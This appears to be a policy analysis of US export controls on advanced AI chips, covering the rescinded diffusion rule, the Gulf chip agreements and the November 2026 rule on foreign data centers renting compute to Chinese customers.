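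Diplomatic goodwill alone cannot have counted for much, though. In April the same administration had announced a 31% tariff on Swiss goods, and it imposed or threatened tariffs on nearly every other country that had complained about the chip rule. It was willing to offend these governments when it saw a benefit.

The objecting governments also put little pressure on Washington. None of those described here retaliated over the rule or announced that it would switch to Chinese chips. They asked for explanations, hired lobbyists, spoke to ministers and prepared to comply. These are normal ways to influence a policy, but they work only if the other government is willing to listen.

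BIS dropped the limits for every country, including those whose governments had made no visible effort to get relief. This also suggests that individual protests did not decide the outcome. If they had, one would expect Poland or Switzerland to have moved into the top tier while quieter countries stayed where they were. The foreign complaints gave the administration a useful argument and perhaps made its decision easier, but there is little sign that they forced it.

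The EU's next negotiation with Washington also suggests limited bargaining power. *EU to curb AI chip flows to China* (Bermingham, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the EU accepted 15% tariffs on 70% of its exports to the United States. The deal also included $40 billion of American AI chips, along with security standards to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs* quotes the technology expert Pablo Chavez, who warned that those standards could bring back "a de facto tiering system under another name".

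## What did Washington ask of other countries after dropping the rule?

At first, Washington asked little of most countries. It warned companies everywhere against using Huawei's AI chips, and it negotiated separately with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which still needed licenses under the 2023 controls and had money to invest in the United States. Officials drafted a general replacement for the diffusion rule but withdrew it in March 2026. Until November 2026, most countries had no published conditions to meet and no deal of their own.

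### The warning about Huawei's chips

On May 13, 2025, the day it stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, BIS issued *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). It names three Huawei processors, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and covers any other chip from a Chinese company that is powerful enough to fall under export control entry 3A090. BIS warned that anyone who used these chips without its permission, in the United States or abroad, risked fines, prison or the loss of export privileges.

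General Prohibition 10 is the ban on knowingly buying, using or servicing items involved in a violation of the EAR. BIS applies it to chips designed in China by the following steps:

1. The chips probably depend on American design software, or on machines made with American technology. The foreign direct product rule would then bring them under US jurisdiction.
2. Someone therefore probably needed a license to send the design to the factory, and another to send the finished chips back to the designer. Huawei's involvement could also require one, because it is on the Entity List.
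3. If nobody obtained these licenses, the production of the chips broke US rules.
4. Anyone who has read the guidance knows that a violation is highly probable, which counts as knowledge under the EAR.

A Malaysian company that buys Ascend servers from a Malaysian distributor could therefore violate American rules without dealing with any Americans. BIS advises buyers to confirm with their supplier that the necessary licenses exist. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) says a company can rebut the presumption in theory but would find it hard in practice. BIS promised not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely to test what it can do.

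BIS took this method from the sanctions on Russia. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains that BIS had usually applied the prohibition to companies that reported their own violations and then needed permission to handle the goods again. In 2022 it published a list of aircraft that had flown to Russia, apparently in violation of the controls, so that nobody who serviced them could claim not to know. The evidence for the chip guidance is weaker, because BIS presumes a violation for entire models of chip, whereas it had identified each aircraft individually.

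In meetings with industry, BIS officials have also said that the prohibition could cover a company that supplies any part for a server containing a restricted Chinese chip, or that updates software supporting the chip. Lichtenbaum, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, finds the legal basis for this broad reading unclear. A company that sells a power supply for such a server is arguably not using or servicing the chip, and only the chip is connected with a violation.

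Within days, BIS revised its announcement, which had said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. According to The Japan Times, the new version dropped that phrase and warned only of the "risks" of using them. China accused the United States of undermining the trade talks the two countries had just held in Geneva, and its commerce ministry said the substance of the restrictions was the same, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The ministry was right that the guidance's reach had not changed, since it still addressed companies abroad. But the new wording was more accurate, because BIS had originally presented a presumption as an established violation.

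Two other documents published that day concerned American chips. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, suppliers could need a license if they knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS also asked suppliers to get written confirmation that a data center could run the servers it had ordered, and to examine sites above 10 megawatts more closely. It warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List even if the company had broken no American law.

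These documents gave data center operators reasons to be careful but, unlike the diffusion rule, no way to earn approval. Following them only reduced an operator's risk of punishment.

### The agreements with the Gulf states

On May 15, 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a planned five-gigawatt data center campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus and operate it with American partners. Only large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers could use the computing power, and the two governments would work together to check customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a larger American role, saying American companies would operate the data centers.

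The official statements did not include the number of chips the UAE would get. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* cites press reports of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* adds that G42 would keep 20% of them, or 100,000 a year. If those were all B300s, G42 would receive about 6 billion TPP a year. The diffusion rule would have let G42, as a national validated end user, accumulate a total of about 5 billion TPP by 2027.

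In return, according to the White House, as reported by the Arab Times, the UAE promised to build or pay for data centers in the United States as large as those in Abu Dhabi, bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, and protect American technology from diversion. These promises came on top of the $1.4 trillion investment plan announced in March. Saudi Arabia agreed to a $600 billion deal during the same trip, and its new state-backed AI company, Humain, began ordering American chips.

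Licenses took much longer than the announcements suggested. Microsoft said it received permission in September 2025 to send more chips to its Emirati data centers. Press reports that autumn attributed the wait partly to Lutnick, who wanted the UAE to settle its American investments first. G42 and Humain waited until November 19, six months after the Abu Dhabi ceremony. The Commerce Department then authorized up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for each company (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*).

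If each chip is counted as a single B300 processor, 35,000 chips have the computing power of about 133,000 H100s. The diffusion rule, which Washington dropped as too restrictive, would have allowed a national validated end user 100,000 H100s by that date. G42's first approval was therefore only about a third larger than what it might have had under the rule. Humain said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 chips, about 17 times as many as it had permission to receive.

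The UAE gained much more in July 2026, when BIS published *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) in the Federal Register. BIS moved the country into Country Group A:5, a list of close partners, but kept the license requirement for advanced chips and exempted only certain recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, though not state-owned companies or government contractors.
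- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep their status.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

Other companies can ask to join the list, and the secretary of commerce must decide within 30 days. The rule does not cap the number of chips. BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's export control system, its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States and its part in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also links the change to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy toward Iran.

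Qatar got its own agreement on November 23, 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) reports a limit of 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with 200,000 for American companies' data centers in Qatar and 100,000 for the national company, QAI. It also mentions requirements for physical access, remote access and customer checks, similar to those in earlier Gulf deals.

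| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total chips | Reported 500,000 a year | Humain planned to buy 600,000 | Up to 300,000 through 2028 |
| Approved for the national company | 35,000 for G42 in November 2025, license-free access since July 2026 | 35,000 for Humain in November 2025 | Up to 100,000 for QAI |
| Role of American companies | Operate data centers and receive a reported 80% of the chips | Supply chips; xAI is Humain's partner in a planned 500-megawatt site | Receive up to 200,000 chips |
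| Economic promises | $1.4 trillion of investment over ten years, and matching data centers in the United States | $600 billion deal | Economic partnership of at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States |

Construction has been slower than the totals in the table might suggest. In May 2025, the Emirati ambassador said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that the campus would have its first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned capacity, in 2026. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described those 200 megawatts as expected in late October 2026, although the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says 500 megawatts will come online that year. In Saudi Arabia, Humain and Nvidia announced plans in October 2026 for about 27,000 processors, with installation to start that quarter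 and large-scale deployment from mid-2027.

The Commerce Department has published the Qatari chip limits, and the July 2026 rule names the companies that can receive chips in the UAE without a license, but the government has described the deals' security terms only in outline. The announcements don't make clear whether G42 must meet standards like those in the diffusion rule, or what would happen if the UAE invested less than it promised.

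### What Washington asked of its allies

Most American allies needed no license for chips, so Washington had less to offer them. It wanted them to stop their companies from selling China what American companies could not. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that the government persuade allies to adopt matching export controls and, if they refused, use the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs, which penalize a country for its dealings with another. If a Dutch company sold China a machine part that American suppliers were barred from selling, Washington could claim jurisdiction over the part or impose a tariff on Dutch goods.

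The Action Plan also recommended working with groups of willing countries rather than through treaty bodies in which many governments must agree. Its recommendations were not binding. The plan relied more on threats than the diffusion rule had, but it was clearer about the behavior Washington wanted. Some members of Congress have tried to turn the idea into law through the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. Hancock reports that in November 2026 congressional leaders were trying to attach the MATCH Act and other chip bills to the annual defense act.

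On the day the White House released the plan, Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, AI models, security and applications, each aimed at particular countries. The government can back the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic support. The companies must still comply with export controls, including any license requirement for the destination country.

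Under the program, Washington asks nothing formal of foreign governments, but a country that buys chips, cloud services and models together may find it hard to switch suppliers later. Alexander Capri of the National University of Singapore told Tom's Hardware, for *America's AI chip rules keep changing*, that American policy was now about "building dependence and reliance on America".

In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that matter to the AI supply chain. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes its founding declaration as an agreement on economic security. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Britain and Israel joined at the start, and Qatar, the UAE and India signed in early 2026. The members promise to cooperate on minerals, chips, energy and data centers and to protect sensitive technology. The declaration is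 not a treaty, however, and gives them no right to buy chips.

Joining Pax Silica has not protected countries from new controls. Singapore was among the first to sign, and less than a year later BIS imposed a license requirement on it. The UAE had to wait for a separate rule before selected buyers could get chips without a license. Pax Silica may help officials coordinate policy, but a government planning a data center cannot rely on it for access to chips.

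The administration came closest to a general system in early 2026. News agencies that saw a draft rule reported that officials were considering simpler treatment for small orders and much stricter terms for the largest ones. For projects of 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's country might have had to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. This would have extended the Gulf bargain to any country that wanted to build on that scale. In March the administration withdrew the draft, leaving the diffusion rule unenforced but not formally repealed.

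While Washington was asking other countries to restrict sales to China, it began to allow some American sales there in return for money. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, and in December Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 there in exchange for a 25% share. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government arranged to collect the 25% as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. The January 2026 rule from BIS requires laboratory tests in the United States before export, limits shipments of a product to China to half the number sold for use in the United States, and requires exporters to certify that no American order will be delayed. That last condition resembles the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority over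 customers in China and other countries of concern. The Senate added the bill to its defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports the scale of the approvals. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s in China than through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore.

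### Published rules compared with separate deals

In January 2025 a Malaysian operator could read the diffusion rule's conditions, estimate the cost of meeting them, and decide whether to invest, but a year later it had no comparable published rule to consult. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export control official, told Tom's Hardware that existing business was largely continuing but that companies could not tell whether Washington would restrict a country after they had built there. Some held back investment, while others hurried to build before the policy changed. Southeast Asia still attracted more than $55 billion of investment in 2025, so the uncertainty did not stop construction.

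A deal can be more predictable for the country that has one. Qatar knows how many chips it may receive through 2028, whereas the diffusion rule gave no country figures beyond 2027. Publishing a policy also doesn't guarantee that it will last, and the diffusion rule was dropped after four months. But deals depend on politics too, and G42's exemption runs for only nine months. The main advantage of a published rule here is that countries without a deal also know what to expect.

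The case for deals is stronger on leverage, because an American negotiator can ask each government for what it has to offer. The UAE had money, energy and military cooperation, and it promised to fund data centers in the United States, which standard security conditions would not have produced. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Tom's Hardware that the alternative to American AI chips was "no AI chips", which suggests that Washington could demand a lot from buyers.

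That leverage works only where BIS requires a license and is willing to refuse one. According to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), Nvidia said in November 2026 that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. Israel belongs to a country group that BIS had exempted from the 2023 license requirement, so Washington had no similar license to trade for concessions. In the UAE, BIS removed the requirement for the most important buyers before the matching investments were complete. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return. BIS could answer that it valued the UAE's military help, and it can still withdraw the exemptions. But the Emirati promises about data centers would be easier to enforce if keeping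 them were a published condition for receiving chips.

Both approaches take officials a lot of work. The diffusion rule's country limits would have needed constant revision. Negotiation suits a few rich buyers with enormous projects, but even for them, approving 70,000 chips for two companies took six months. BIS estimates that its UAE rule will eliminate about 50 license applications a year, saving 25 hours of paperwork and $950. The estimate leaves out the time senior officials spend on the deals, which probably exceeds the hours saved.

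Reusing the same terms would reduce the work of negotiating. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that the Emirati and Saudi partnerships could become prototypes for others, and the Qatari agreement seems to follow them. But if most deals end up with the same security requirements, there is little reason not to publish those requirements. Other governments could then prepare before negotiations began, and BIS could negotiate only the amounts and investments with each country.

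Equal treatment is the standard the deals have the most trouble meeting. The diffusion rule also treated countries unequally, and its three tiers ignored differences between countries such as Poland and Saudi Arabia, which deals can take into account. But the rule stated what a company had to do to qualify. The UAE rule names eight American companies, and their competitors must apply to be added, with no published security standards to meet.

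In the UAE rule, BIS says it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, but gives no reason for singling out the firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the decision and called for Lutnick to testify. The investment does not prove that MGX received a favor, and BIS may have had good security reasons. But without published criteria, BIS cannot easily show that it would have made the same promise to another firm with the same safeguards.

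## What does the November 2026 rule demand of data centers and countries?

The November 2026 rule again published conditions for countries without a deal. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. They also need a license to send these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are, unless the recipient is an American company.

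BIS published the rule (91 FR 74970), but it announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS licensing officers will still have to interpret the rule and decide on applications.

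### The gap in the earlier controls

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that an export occurs when hardware or code leaves the United States, or when someone abroad can download the code. A customer who runs a program on a distant server and gets back only the results receives no hardware or code, so no export has occurred.

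After 2022, this meant a company in Shanghai needed a license to import an H100 but could rent thousands of more powerful chips abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, would use them. The next month, the Financial Times reported that most of the roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips owned by Datasection, a Japanese data center company, were reserved for the Chinese company Tencent. Neither arrangement appears to have broken American rules.

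The license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries did not apply, because Indosat and Datasection are not Chinese and they kept the chips. BIS had addressed remote access inside China before it did so elsewhere. Its January 2026 rule on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, requires Chinese buyers to screen their customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. For ten months, a data center in Jakarta with better chips than the H200 generally had no such duty.

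Congress was working on a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in 2024 and passed the current bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026.

The November rule uses the powers BIS already had. It makes the license for the hardware depend on who will use the data center, but it does not treat renting out computing power as an export. Wiley's alert therefore concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position but not entirely abandoned it.

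This method leaves out chips that never go abroad. If a data center in Virginia buys its chips in the United States, a Chinese company can apparently still rent them without a license under the new control. The bill would let BIS regulate that rental too.

### When a data center needs a license

The new control is section 744.24 of the regulations. Suppose a French company orders 5,000 B300 chips for a data center near Marseille and plans to rent 300 of them to a Chinese carmaker. Sending the chips to France, a close American partner, would normally require no license. But the 300 rented chips total 18 million TPP, above the threshold of 12 million, so the supplier needs a license if it knows about the plan.

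The license requirement apparently covers the whole order. Morrison Foerster describes the control as applying to chips for use in a data center that provides more than the threshold to Chinese customers, not only to the chips those customers use. A Chinese customer renting 6% of the data center would require the operator to have a license for all 5,000 chips. Many operators may decide that such a customer is not worth the delay.

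The control depends on where the customer is headquartered, and the data center can be anywhere outside the United States. A summary in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) instead mentions data centers "in arms-embargoed nations".

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s or 200 B300s. Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72 chips, and each rack has about 4.3 million TPP, so a data center can rent out two full racks to Chinese companies but not three. Indosat's 2,300 chips total about 92 million TPP, more than seven times the threshold.

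12 million TPP is very little by frontier standards. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights. But they could still train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. On 760 H800s, this would take about five months. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, as Egan estimates, a developer in late 2026 could match V3 on those chips in about three weeks.

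BIS says it wants to prevent access at a level that "can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". The threshold serves that aim if "advanced" means close to the frontier, but it does much less to stop a Chinese company from training a model as good as the best from two years earlier.

TPP also measures how fast chips can calculate, not how long a customer uses them. A Chinese company that rents 250 B300s for a weekend appears to exceed the threshold, while one that rents 190 for three years appears not to, although the second does far more computing.

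Operators may be unsure whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them combined. If six Chinese companies each rent 3 million TPP, their total is 18 million, but none is over the threshold alone. The word "aggregate" in the threshold suggests that the total counts, as does Morrison Foerster's reference to compute provided to "companies". However, one passage of BIS's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity". Given this ambiguity, a cautious operator will use the total.

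**Linked data centers.** BIS counts data centers as one if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between them. If the French company has two such sites and provides 8 million TPP to Chinese customers at each, it is over the threshold. This could affect large cloud companies the most, because they routinely connect their data centers. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

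The limit applies to data centers, not to the Chinese companies that rent from them. A company could rent 11 million TPP from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 110 million, or about 1,800 B300s. Chips spread out this way are poorly suited to training one large model, which requires them to exchange data constantly, but they could run a finished model for many users.

The rule applies the existing headquarters test to a data center's customers. It also covers indirect access, so the French company cannot avoid the test by renting the chips to a Singaporean reseller that it knows will serve the carmaker.

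According to BIS, data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence", including on direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries. A Chinese investor's minority stake in a German customer would not by itself make that customer Chinese under the headquarters test, but a data center operator is still expected to find out about the stake. These checks may be the most expensive part of the rule for a cloud company with thousands of business customers, even if none of them are Chinese.

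BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which videos or products to show each user. The exemption is valuable to Chinese companies with large shopping and social media businesses abroad. But the same chips can be switched from ranking videos to training a language model, so a data center operator that relies on the exemption needs some way of knowing what its customer is running.

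If the carmaker becomes a customer only after the chips have arrived in France, the operator will need a license before it provides more than 12 million TPP. In its questions and answers on the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security had told the owner of the chips to apply for approved status. Under the new rule, the duty may fall on the owner, the operator or another party that makes the transfer. An operator can also apparently cross the threshold without making any decision itself, for example if a Chinese group buys a German company that already rents 300 B300s, because the customer then has a Chinese parent.

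The November 2026 rule sets no minimum for American content, so companies cannot rely on the de minimis rule. If a server made in Mexico contains a covered American chip, a supplier who knows the server is going to a prohibited kind of data center needs a license, even if the chip makes up only 20% of the server's value.

**License decisions.** BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban large rentals to Chinese companies outright. This standard is more lenient than the presumption of denial that Chinese subsidiaries face when they try to buy chips abroad. But it gives applicants little idea of their chances. An operator negotiating a three-year contract with a Chinese customer has to tell the customer that the contract depends on BIS granting a license.

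### Data centers that already had Chinese customers

Operators that were providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or risk restrictions on future exports to them. BIS also lets some shipments already in transit when the rule took effect arrive under the old terms if they do so within 30 days.

The 90-day requirement has a weaker legal basis than the control on new shipments. A data center that received its chips in 2025 and has served the same Chinese customer ever since is not exporting anything and has not changed how the chips are used. It is continuing a service that BIS had said since 2009 was outside its rules. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of such earlier arrangements.

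BIS may not need to win that argument, because an operator that wants to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips cannot easily ignore a threat to its future supplies, even if it thinks a court would side with it on past purchases. The threat matters less to a company that already has all the chips it wants and intends to run them until they wear out.

The public can comment until January 19, 2027, which leaves BIS only four weeks to revise the rule before the deadline for existing operators. If BIS raises the threshold in response to comments, some companies may already have canceled contracts or applied for licenses unnecessarily.

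### The five countries

The one reason BIS gives for adding license requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil is a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted from there. The 2023 country controls had not required a license for any of the five. The secretary of commerce can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

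News reports and earlier American complaints suggest why officials chose most of these countries. Chinese demand accounts for much of Malaysia's data center growth, and Washington seemed ready in 2025 to put controls on Malaysia and Thailand because of smuggling. The INF Tech arrangement was in Indonesia, and US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips.

Brazil is the only one of the five outside Southeast Asia, and the reason for including it is less obvious. In December 2025, TikTok announced a data center in the Brazilian state of Ceará that would cost more than 200 billion reais, or about $38 billion. Concern about Chinese use of chips in Brazil may partly explain its inclusion. But TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is headquartered in China and would need a license for its own chips in any country. The new requirement has more effect if a Brazilian company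 owns the chips.

The list of countries only loosely matches the remote-access problem. Datasection's chips for Tencent are in Japan, a close American partner that is not on the list. Section 744.24 covers such arrangements in any country, so BIS did not need the country requirement to control known rentals to Chinese companies. The requirement helps mainly when a buyer lies about its customers or plans to resell the chips, because officials can examine the buyer before anything is shipped, but honest buyers, such as a Thai bank, have to go through the same process.

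Governments have also been given a task. BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and it names several possible consequences:

- restrictions on the country's exports to the United States
- new license requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status in the American export control system
- placing people or companies involved on the Entity List, or temporarily banning exports to them.

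The import restrictions are the most unusual item on this list, since they could hurt a country's clothing or car industry over something that happened in a data center. BIS does not define "tolerate" in its summary of the rule. The word could cover a government that refuses to investigate a company suspected of evasion, or one that merely has no law against what the company did.

The summary also does not explain how one of the five countries could get the license requirement lifted. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit to export or transship American AI chips, which was a step in the direction Washington wanted. BIS still included Malaysia in November 2026. The diffusion rule had a similar weakness.

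### The exemption for American companies

The license requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. In return, suppliers must report on these shipments, every month according to Stan. The reports could give BIS more current information than the diffusion rule's inventories, which approved companies would have submitted twice a year.

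The exemption covers only the country requirement. If an American cloud company in Malaysia provides 15 million TPP to Chinese customers, its suppliers still need a license under section 744.24.

This difference in treatment has a security rationale, since American companies are easier to prosecute and have more to lose from a ban on future purchases. But the location of a company's headquarters is only a rough guide to how carefully it checks its customers. The exemption covers a small American startup from its first day but excludes a Singaporean telecoms company with a long clean record.

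Companies from allied countries are worse off under the November rule than under the diffusion rule. Under the diffusion rule, a Japanese or German cloud provider could have applied for universal VEU status on nearly the same terms as an American one and then built in Malaysia without a license for each shipment. Now it needs a license there, while its American competitor does not. Washington had asked Japan and other partners to adopt matching export controls, but it gave their companies no corresponding advantage in the five countries.

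The rule makes it more attractive for local firms to house another company's chips than to run their own cloud services. A Malaysian company can avoid the delay of a license if it provides a building, electricity and cooling for Microsoft's chips, but not if it buys the chips itself and competes with Microsoft for local customers. BIS presents the exemption as part of a policy against diversion, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies a head start in some of the fastest-growing markets for data centers.

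### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The November 2026 rule formally ended most of the diffusion rule, 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it. It removed the "worldwide licensing requirement" for advanced chips, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) calls it, along with several license exceptions. It also removed entry 4E091, which controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models.

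For countries such as Poland, Switzerland and India, the written rules now match what BIS had already been doing, and suppliers no longer have to rely on a press release. The older requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 are back in the text, so sales to countries such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia still need a license.

The end of the control on model weights matters for remote access because the November rule restricts computing power but not the resulting model. A Chinese company that trains a model on 10 million TPP in Thailand can take the weights home without a license under the old entry for weights. The rule roughly follows CNAS's fallback proposal, which was to check who uses very large amounts of computing power.

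BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without it, section 744.24 could not have covered most Taiwanese-made chips bound for a data center in Marseille. BIS gave up the general license requirement but kept the legal claim that would let it bring one back.

It also kept License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store them. Malaysia tests and packages about 13% of the world's chips. A license requirement there without a manufacturing exception could have slowed supplies to buyers everywhere, including in the United States.

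A less noticed part of the rule removes some of the ways a foundry can overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is a restricted data-center chip. The change applies to designers in places that need a license for AI chips, unless BIS has approved or authorized them. A startup in Singapore that designs an advanced chip for cars may have more trouble getting it made in Taiwan than one in California. BIS wants more control over companies that use foreign factories to make chips they could not make at home, but the change also affects designers in the five countries that have no connection with China.

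### Early responses

Singapore asked for details of the rule, which suggests that the United States had not consulted it much beforehand, even though it is a member of Pax Silica. Its public response was still mild. A public quarrel could lead to accusations that Singapore tolerates evasion, which the rule threatens to punish.

Companies will respond formally in comments due by January 19, but lawyers who advise them have already identified likely complaints. Morrison Foerster says it expected some of the changes, but that others were a surprise and will have major implications for many industries. It singles out the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers as subjects for comment. Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited" and tells data center operators, exporters and chipmakers to revise their compliance procedures.

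A data center company can object to the threshold by arguing that 200 B300s are too few to threaten anyone and that the limit will shrink with each generation of chips. Those who want tighter controls can reply, citing DeepSeek V3, that a patient developer can do a lot with that many. BIS could address part of each complaint by measuring chips and time together, for example by capping each customer's annual chip-hours, but operators would then have to track usage more closely.

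### The two rules compared

| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | License requirement worldwide, with an exception for 18 partner countries and limits for about 150 others | License requirement for five added countries and for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with some exceptions; elsewhere only for data centers with large Chinese or other D:5 customers |
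| Caps | 790 million TPP per middle-group country for 2025 to 2027, with separate and larger amounts for approved companies | No country caps; 12 million TPP for D:5 and Macau customers per data center or linked group before a license is needed |
| Duties on operators | For approved companies: ownership tests, FedRAMP High, guards, staff vetting, inventories and inspections | Checks on customers and their owners; a license before exceeding the threshold, and any conditions attached to it |
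| Treatment of US firms | Universal status available, with at least 50% of their computing power in the United States and at most 7% in any one middle-group country | Exempt from the license requirement in the five countries if suppliers report shipments |
| Model weights | License requirement for the most powerful closed models | No control |
| Consultation | Comments after publication, for 120 days; most duties due to start after 120 days | Comments after publication, for 60 days; in force on the day of publication |

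For most countries, the November rule is much lighter than the diffusion rule. Switzerland no longer has a quota, and an Indian company can build a data center with 100,000 H100s for Indian customers without asking BIS for permission. American companies can put as much of their computing power in Brazil as they like. BIS has also dropped the detailed security standards, so an operator in India with no Chinese customers has fewer duties to protect its chips from theft than it would have had as an approved company under the earlier rule.

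Chinese companies that rent chips abroad face stricter terms than they did under the diffusion rule. That rule mainly restricted what they could do with the chips, since approved data centers could not let them train models using more than 10²⁶ operations without permission. The new threshold counts computing power for almost any purpose, including running a finished model, and three racks of B300s are enough to reach it. This broader coverage better suits BIS's stated concern, because military planners and hackers can get much use from models that others have already trained.

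A Malaysian operator with only local customers may be worse off under the new rule, even though the country cap is gone and no other numerical limit has replaced it. In 2025 the operator could have counted on a presumption of approval until Malaysia had used up the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. Now it is not promised any quantity.

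## Can the United States enforce its chip rules in other countries?

The United States can enforce its chip rules much more effectively against some foreign companies than against others. A cloud company that will want new Nvidia chips next year has good reason to obey, because BIS can cut off its supply. A broker that sets up a company for one large order, ships the servers to China and disappears has little to lose. Since November 2026, BIS has also had to find out who rents computing power abroad, which is harder to observe than a chip's location.

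### How BIS learns what happens to a chip

Exporters do most of the checking. Before a sale, they are supposed to find out who the buyer is, whether its data center exists and who will use the chips. But Nvidia mostly sells to server makers, which sell to cloud companies and resellers, so it may never deal with the final user. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that diversion happens among "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

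BIS now relies more on punishment to make companies check. Powers (2026) finds in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that fines are rising while government training has slowed. Large fines get the attention of companies with legal departments, but a small reseller in Johor that has never read the EAR may need the training more.

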